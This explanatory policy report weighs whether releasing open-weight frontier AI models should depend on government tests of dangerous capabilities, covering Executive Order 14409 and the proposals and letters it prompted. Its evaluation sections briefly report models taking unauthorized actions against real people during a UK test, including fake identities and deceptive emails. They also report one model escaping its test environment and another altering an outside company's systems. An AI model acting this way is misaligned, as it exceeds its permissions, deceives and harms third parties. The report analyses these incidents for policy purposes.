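# Should the release of open-weight frontier AI models depend on government tests of dangerous capabilities?

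## What open-weight release and government testing are, and the rules in force

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Examples include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude Mythos, stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers use it through an interface the developer controls. The United States and British governments now test frontier models, the most capable models available, for abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or produce a biological weapon. In June 2026 the United States ordered a procedure for running these tests before release. The procedure requires the developer's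 consent, and press reports in August said open-weight models were exempt. AI companies, officials and lawmakers disagree about whether the government should also be able to delay, limit or forbid publishing weights when its tests find a dangerous capability.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. The program specifies the calculations that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next, and the weights determine what that prediction is. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. Whatever the model learns, from French grammar to the workings of a network protocol, is stored in the weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

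Open weights are not quite the same as open source. A developer can release a model's weights but withhold the training data, the full code and the training process, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, makes the same distinction. People who download the weights can therefore use and alter a model they could not have built. Officials and journalists often call both open-weight and open-source models "open models".

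Users of a closed model send prompts and receive answers through a system the developer controls. The developer can filter prompts and answers, keep logs, suspend accounts, replace the model with a safer version or withdraw it. Anthropic relied on that control in April 2026, when it warned that Mythos was adept at finding computer vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. These controls don't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. They can run it on a private machine where nobody keeps a record, and they can leave out the filters, which are usually separate programs. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to add a skill or weaken its tendency to refuse certain requests.

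Most people want these freedoms for ordinary reasons. Banks, retailers and software companies like open-weight models because they can control what they spend, where their data is kept and how the model behaves, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The coding company Cursor fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model into its own product, which is significantly cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's offerings, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But a bank that adapts a model to its compliance rules uses the same technique as an intruder who strips out its refusals, so the developer cannot allow the first use without also allowing the second.

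A developer also cannot take back a release. It can delete the files from its own site and change the license, but everyone who has already downloaded the model keeps a working copy and can pass it on, and the developer does not know who most of them are. It cannot correct those copies either, so if someone discovers six months later that the model is better at attacking industrial control systems than anyone had noticed, the old copies keep that ability. With a closed model, the developer can still act on a bad test result that arrives after launch, but with open weights, no decision made after publication binds everyone who has a copy. In *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), an account of the White House's plans, the Russian technology site iXBT says that evaluating such systems before they spread matters much more than trying to restrict them afterwards.

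### Dual-use capabilities and the bodies that test for them

A dual-use capability is one that can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Cyber operations are the clearest example. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can detect highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic says the model has found thousands. A software company can use that ability to find and repair a hole in its own product, while an intruder can use it to find the same hole and get in. Their work is the same until they find the flaw, and it can remain similar afterward because security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw needs urgent repair.

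A model that can guide a user through making a protein helps a laboratory produce a medicine or an industrial enzyme. Some proteins are toxins, and much of the same technique is used to make them. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a researcher at the data company Scale AI used protein synthesis as an example of dual use because the same process can yield a good material or a bad one. The measure that matters for policy is uplift, which is how much better people do at such a task with the model than with the other means they have, such as textbooks, search engines or a knowledgeable colleague.

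Governments look for these abilities with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, rather than what it does by default. Some resemble exams. Scale's benchmark, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognized as potentially dual-use. Because the benchmark tests models rather than the people using them, the results suggest uplift but don't measure it. Other evaluations give the model a practical task, such as penetrating a simulated network.

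Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using tools, prompting or further training to bring out a model's full ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model evaluator, gave two closed models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety classifiers before testing them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. This setup is artificial for a closed model, because ordinary customers cannot turn off the classifiers, but any competent downloader of an open-weight model can arrange something close to it. Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards on would therefore reveal little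 about the model after release.

In the United States the civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The center works by agreement with AI companies. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that leading companies volunteered under President Biden to share details of their models with the newly created division. In May 2026 CAISI reached voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center is small, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

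CAISI has also tested open-weight models. The Decoder reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI judged it closer to the older GPT-5. CAISI also claimed that the gap was widening, which The Decoder doubted because the gap has held fairly steady on the independent Artificial Analysis index. Published weights are easy to test because anyone can download them without permission, but such tests come too late to affect the release.

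The June 2026 executive order gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks. UK AISI remains an important tester of American models, but its access also depends on goodwill. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review, according to a Politico story relayed in Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior official.

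### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and an accompanying procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as August 1.

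The test is a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities." The agencies were to set a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a developer has no guarantee of learning its model's score or how close it came to the threshold.

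The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE, citing Politico.

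The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. The order envisages an interval in which selected organizations use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can use it. Section 2 fits this purpose. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order thus treats the same models as both a danger and a remedy. This sequence suits closed models well because their developers can widen access in steps. A developer of open weights could also share them in confidence first, but the final step would release the model to everyone at once.

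Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorizes the government to require developers to get a license or any other advance approval before they build, publish or distribute a new AI model. The clause keeps officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but it does not prohibit licensing, and it leaves Congress free to create such a power by statute.

The order does not specify what happens after a worrying result. The designation allows early access and the selection of partners, but the order sets no standard that a covered model must meet before release and gives no official the power to postpone its release. The benchmark also does not cover biology. A model that gave strong help with producing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, whatever a biological evaluation found.

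The order does not mention open weights. Its definition is based on cyber capability, regardless of how a developer distributes the model, so an open-weight model that passed the threshold would qualify. Any exemption for open weights would come from the framework that officials wrote afterwards.

### The exemption reported in August 2026

On August 4, administration officials presented that framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Almost all public information about its contents comes from anonymous sources who described the private meeting to reporters, so it is less reliable than the text of the order.

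Nolan, writing in Fortune, pieced together the fullest description of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Companies should submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. Various officials run the review, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's own employees may have limited access.

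Accounts of the exemption agree that the review excludes open-weight models but differ on which countries' models are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people who said the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, and they named no country. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Xinhua both referred to models made by US companies. Bloomberg's story, which The Straits Times carried, began by reporting that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing.

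These versions may well be compatible. Xinhua's sources said that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. If the framework defines its scope that way, it excludes every open-weight model, American or Chinese, and each outlet reported the part its readers would care about. Nobody outside the meeting can confirm this without the text. The difference matters because officials could reverse an exemption meant to encourage American open models, whereas Chinese models may be absent only because a voluntary American program has little influence over a company in Beijing.

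The exemption also looked provisional from the start. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on August 5 that officials had told the same meeting they were considering including open-weight models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross came closest to an on-the-record explanation when he told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The administration's restraint has a precedent in a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which advised the government to monitor open weights but not to restrict them for now.

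Nolan found that some makers of open-weight models object to being exempt from the voluntary program, because customers may come to prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved, and because companies were unsure whether they could submit an open-weight model even if they wished to. Participation may not be entirely optional for developers of closed models. Some industry representatives told American media that releasing a model without the review would be risky, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." If he is right, the exemption spares open-weight developers a real burden, although the order's wording makes the review voluntary.

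On August 12 WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the discussions and a White House official, that the administration planned to bring open models into the framework once they reached the level of frontier systems, which then included Mythos and GPT-5.6. PYMNTS described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of what companies had heard on August 4. According to iXBT, the change was due in the coming months. The White House had published no revised text, thresholds or list of models.

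Which open-weight models are tested would depend on how officials define "frontier level." If they fix it at the ability Mythos had in 2026, open-weight models will reach it sooner or later and be reviewed. If the level rises with each new closed model, an open-weight model that trails by eight months could match the abilities that alarmed officials in Washington in April and still be considered too weak to test.

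No public announcement appears to have put the plan into effect by early December 2026. On September 9, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked the president to release the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that it was still unpublished.

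On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights. They committed their companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Those passages do not mention open weights. They do refer to monitoring models "during training and deployment," but a company cannot monitor a model that other people run on their own servers. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and it appoints no government auditor and prescribes no common test, according to Business Standard's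 *US AI accord*. On December 3, officials and the companies met and set dates for the auditors and the board reviews. The White House statement, as summarized in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), also did not mention open weights.

Congress may take up the subject. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also describes a proposal by the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, to give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. State and European Union laws impose their own duties on some developers.

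Suppose a company is a week from publishing the weights of a new model, and a government test finds that the model can break into well-defended networks with little human help. Order 14409 lets officials run such a test if the company agrees, but it does not let them act on the result against the company's wishes. A release condition, which is a rule that makes publication depend on the result of an evaluation, could give them that power. Such a rule might require a few weeks' delay while defenders patch their systems, allow access only through a controlled host, or forbid publication.

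## The case for letting test results restrict a release

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement the company published on July 27, rejecting a ban and asking for mandatory safety tests instead.

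### Amodei's statement

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

Amodei opposes a ban because he thinks it would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most. One is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights are irrelevant to that danger, and he suggested that the worst model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. The other danger is that people use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems,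 meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones here because their developers lose control of them. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban that applies to those businesses would not stop them.

He proposed three other measures. Two are tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The third is mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. He spoke approvingly of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government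 would have to take part, and he thought it might because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten China too.

Amodei favored testing models one by one because nobody knows in advance how dangerous a given open release would be. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, but he wanted to settle the question by testing. He also pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer. Under his approach, a very capable open-weight model could pass the tests.

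Testing a model can settle only part of this disagreement. Tests can show that the model writes working exploits, but whether attackers or defenders gain more from them also depends on how fast hospitals and utilities install patches.

### What would happen to a model that failed

The July statement does not specify what happens after a failed test. A law that requires testing might only require a company to run the tests and disclose the results, or it might forbid the release of a model that does badly. Anthropic had been clearer in June, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He wrote that the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed."

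This was a change in what he asked of governments. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. He still conceded that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information they need.

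The comparison with airplanes fails because the release of open weights can't be reversed. An aviation regulator can ground the fleet if it discovers a fault after certification, but a regulator that approves open weights has to make the right decision before they are released.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), also from June, describes how an agency might use such a power. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training), but only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An independent evaluator would review their risk assessments. The agency could act if, for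 example, a company skipped a required evaluation or an assessment found that its models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards active.

Anthropic listed three possible remedies that lawmakers could combine: fines, a ban on a company deploying further covered models until it corrects its violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already deployed. It also suggested protections against abuse, such as requiring the agency to ask a court to impose the remedy.

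These remedies suit closed models much better than open ones. A fine or a hold on the company's next model punishes the developer but leaves the dangerous weights in circulation, and limits on the use of a deployed model do little to constrain someone who already has the file. To keep dangerous weights from spreading, the evaluator would have to finish testing and the agency would have to decide before the weights are published. The framework has no special rule for open weights that would require this.

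The framework's scope also fits poorly with Amodei's call to test all sufficiently capable models. A company could train a highly capable model and give it away, yet fall outside the framework because it earned little from the model and spent less than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic anticipated part of this problem and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

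Anthropic would give the government more power than its main competitors would. OpenAI proposes an evaluator that could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of market access, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

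### MacCarthy's argument and the Muse Spark models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that mandatory reviews have no force unless the government also bans dangerous models that fail them. He wrote this nine days after officials presented the testing framework at the White House. Like Amodei, he opposes a general ban on open models. He would ban only the models that failed.

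He starts from the view that every AI developer should have a duty to reduce the foreseeable risks of its model to an acceptable level. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not make the model safer, so it should not exempt the developer from that duty. He acknowledged that closed models have caused some of the most disturbing incidents. But researchers also reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, had escaped its test environment without breaking into anyone else's systems.

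MacCarthy's main example was two versions of the same Meta model: Muse Spark 1.1, which was closed, and Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, the outside testing company Irregular misconfigured the environment, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on August 5, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. MacCarthy thought it made no sense to exempt the newer version from the tests that applied to the older one just because anyone could download it.

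On August 10, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to release the weights within weeks. Meta went ahead on October 15, announcing the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open is the same model under a new name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

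Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model had passed release criteria drawn from its own safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). It is unclear whether any government tester saw the model before its release. Meta wrote the criteria and judged that its own model met them. Order 14409 would have given officials no power to stop the release if they had disagreed.

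OpenAI had similarly concluded that its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and published it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes this standard because it keeps shifting and companies apply it without outside oversight. Each new release can raise the level of danger against which the next company compares its model. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

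MacCarthy's case for equal treatment is persuasive for testing, but the same tests can lead to different results for open and closed models. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one will be offered behind filters and account checks and the other will be released with open weights. If the agency considers only what the models can do, both fail and neither can be released. If it also considers the safeguards that will still work after release, the closed model may pass while the open one fails, because users can strip safeguards from open weights. Anthropic's framework would hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, but it would also judge the risk of each model as deployed, with its safeguards. A rule that never mentions open weights could therefore restrict them at a lower level of capability than closed models.

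### The argument from irreversibility

All these proposals rely on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, wrote that open-weight models have "no undo button." The argument that advocates build on this fact has four premises:

1. Before release, nobody can be certain whether a very capable model would help someone cause a catastrophe.
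2. If officials hold back a model that is in fact safe, they can correct the mistake by allowing the release later.
3. If they allow the release of a model that is in fact dangerous, nobody can correct the mistake, because the copies remain in use.
4. When only one of two possible mistakes is correctable, and the other could be catastrophic, officials should demand more evidence before they risk the uncorrectable one.

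On this view, when a test finds signs of a dangerous capability, the government should be able to postpone the model's release until there is better evidence that releasing it is safe.

An episode in the summer of 2026 illustrates the second premise. Axios reported that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after the company and the White House disagreed about how serious a security vulnerability was. The interruption was temporary, whether or not officials had judged the vulnerability correctly.

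Opponents can reply that delay can also do lasting harm. A researcher who needs the model this year may abandon the project. If attackers steal a hospital's patient records while it waits for a better defensive tool, getting the tool later won't restore the patients' privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research," according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A temporary hold can also become permanent if officials fear blame for releasing a bad model more than blame for withholding a useful one.

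This objection shows that the second premise goes too far, because officials who lift a restriction cannot give back what people lost while it was in force. The two mistakes are still not equivalent, because officials can stop the losses from delay whenever they choose, but no one can stop the spread of a published model.

How long a release is worth delaying depends on the size of the risk and on what the extra time would reveal. In a hypothetical case, officials believe there is a 1 percent chance that a model would enable an attack costing $100 billion, and they expect another month of testing to have a 50 percent chance of exposing the danger. The month avoids $500 million of expected damage (0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion), so the delay is worthwhile if a month of public access is worth less than that. If the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, the month avoids only $5 million. If further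 testing would reveal nothing, the delay helps only if defenders use the time to patch their systems.

The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely after a worrying test result, but it cannot justify withholding every capable model for as long as someone can imagine a disaster. It is also a weaker reason when a comparable model is already public, because blocking the new one would leave the old one available.

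Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, weigh "proven risks" against the benefits, and restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they deny that this is evidence of safety and warn that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

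A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed, for example if the model breaks into a realistic simulated network without help. People who require proof of actual damage will call this speculation, but by the time open weights have caused damage, it is too late to restrict their release.

### Tiered release and the stricter view

Özcan and colleagues argue that how openly a company may release a model should depend on how safe the company has shown it to be. They want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and documented test methods with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. One method they favor is the safety case, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. They don't think companies must withdraw existing models, many of which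 may count as low-risk under a credible standard.

For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, they suggest options short of a full release. A developer could let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Or it could let researchers use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that never gives them the weights. A sandbox gives researchers less freedom, but the developer can later withdraw access. With restricted downloads, one careless or dishonest recipient could make the weights public.

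They support their case for common standards with a comparison from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate capability benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks did not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, so the comparison does not establish that R1 was equally dangerous. But no common test existed that could have shown whether it was. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which experts from 30 countries contributed, they also warn that without evaluation in advance, people may recognize a dangerous model only after someone has misused it.

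A stricter position is that some models should stay closed even if tests find nothing wrong. Özcan and colleagues come close to this when they ask whether some models will eventually be too capable to release openly in any safe form. They think keeping such models closed could follow naturally from a sound safety policy and might be the safest course, although it would leave most of the world without access to them. They also hope that better ways of tracing models and their outputs could one day allow more capable models to be released. Amodei raised a related possibility in his June essay, writing that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than he was proposing.

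Evaluators test a model for a limited time, using the elicitation methods then available. Once the weights are public, people can keep trying to elicit dangerous capabilities for years, with better tools and further training. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore weaker evidence about an open-weight model than about a closed one, which the developer can retest and withdraw.

But the two policies treat a passing result differently. Under the kind of release condition MacCarthy wants, a developer may publish a model that passes. Under the stricter rule, a model with enough general capability must stay closed whatever the tests show. This protects against dangers that evaluators missed, but it gives developers no way to earn permission by making a model safer. Amodei's July statement is incompatible with adopting that rule now, because he wants testing to show whether open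 models pose an increased risk and whether developers can mitigate it.

### The charge of commercial interest

Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models, and a capable open-weight model gives its customers a cheaper alternative. Axios reported that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say greater scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors from releasing models. When Anthropic did not sign the July letter, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the missing names were "far more interesting" than the signatures, The Next Web reported.

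Amodei replied that banning the use of Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, and that he opposes a ban. Protecting them "has never been my goal," he wrote. He also supports exempting less capable models from testing, which would spare most small developers the expense. His opposition to the ban counts in his favor, because it would have helped his company. His competitors' behavior also complicates the charge. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models too, and both signed the letter, though OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights.

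The exemption addresses only part of the criticism. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers the right structure. It also notes that a wealthy frontier company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. Mandatory tests would cover the open-weight models closest to the frontier, which are also the most likely to take customers from Anthropic. A threshold set slightly too low would therefore benefit Anthropic even if Amodei's motives were sincere, which is a good reason to accept the firm's advice that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

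## The case against making release depend on government tests

Amodei's July 27 statement followed two open letters to Washington. Startups sent the first on July 22 because they feared losing Chinese models they had built products on. On July 24, a larger coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the second, a general defense of open weights. Both groups were responding to talk of restrictions, not to a proposal for tests, but their arguments make up much of the case against making release depend on tests.

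### The July letters

The coalition's letter appeared a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 but did not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The signatories argued that open weights lower the cost of AI, give customers control over their own data and keep them from depending on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," including the loss of control on which the argument from irreversibility rests. They rejected prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine.

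They asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models." They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal measures against its unlawful uses.

The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The software developer Simon Willison put the total at 235 companies on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft said more than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

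Little can be inferred from a company's signature about whether it thinks release should depend on government tests, because the letter does not address them. "Premature" could describe any restriction or only one that officials impose before they have evidence. The signatories favored "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms," but a company could sign that whether it counts a failed test as a demonstrated harm or wants to see an actual attack first. The longer list of names in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Scale, which built a chemistry benchmark with the government's testing center. It also includes OpenAI, which wants an evaluator without the power to block a model, and Google, whose AI chief has suggested that passing a review could become a condition of market access.

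The startups came closer to stating a position. Their group, the newly formed Little Tech Association, sent its letter on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Under the first of the letter's five principles, American developers would remain free to publish weights unless the government showed that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough, according to a Brazilian account of the letter (Exame, 2026, *'Imposto sobre IA'*).

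That principle allows for a restriction, and a government test is an obvious way to show a material risk. But if developers can decline to be tested, officials will often have no evidence of that risk until the weights are public. The association's standard could therefore stop a dangerous release only if the government could examine the model first. Amodei wants the government to have that power, but Order 14409 withholds it.

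The association also wanted to separate ordinary commercial use from sensitive use. Under its proposal, federal agencies could set stricter requirements for models used in government systems or critical infrastructure if the models are controlled by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. An American company would not face those requirements merely because it hosts or fine-tunes public weights. To show what was at stake, the association cited a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, in which almost half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Nobody has independently verified the figure.

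The ban the startups feared may never have been close to happening. Anonymous sources told Politico that senior officials discussed Chinese open-weight models that week but did not seriously consider an outright ban, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that build and share open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Nvidia opposed "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems" and wanted companies to combine openness with safeguards, rules against misuse and "rigorous evaluation." It did not say who should evaluate models or what should happen to those that did badly. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the alliance and signed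 the coalition's letter. Neither appears to have said publicly whether release should depend on government tests. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

These companies have commercial interests too. Axios pointed out that Nvidia benefits whenever another model creates demand for its chips. That doesn't refute Nvidia's arguments, just as Anthropic's sales of closed models don't refute Amodei's.

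### The dispute over SB 1047

Many of the same arguments appeared in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have tested their own models, and the state attorney general could have sued over violations.

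Supporters of open weights objected that no company can shut down copies on other people's computers. They also feared that developers would be liable for whatever strangers did with modified versions. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several prominent AI researchers still opposed the bill.

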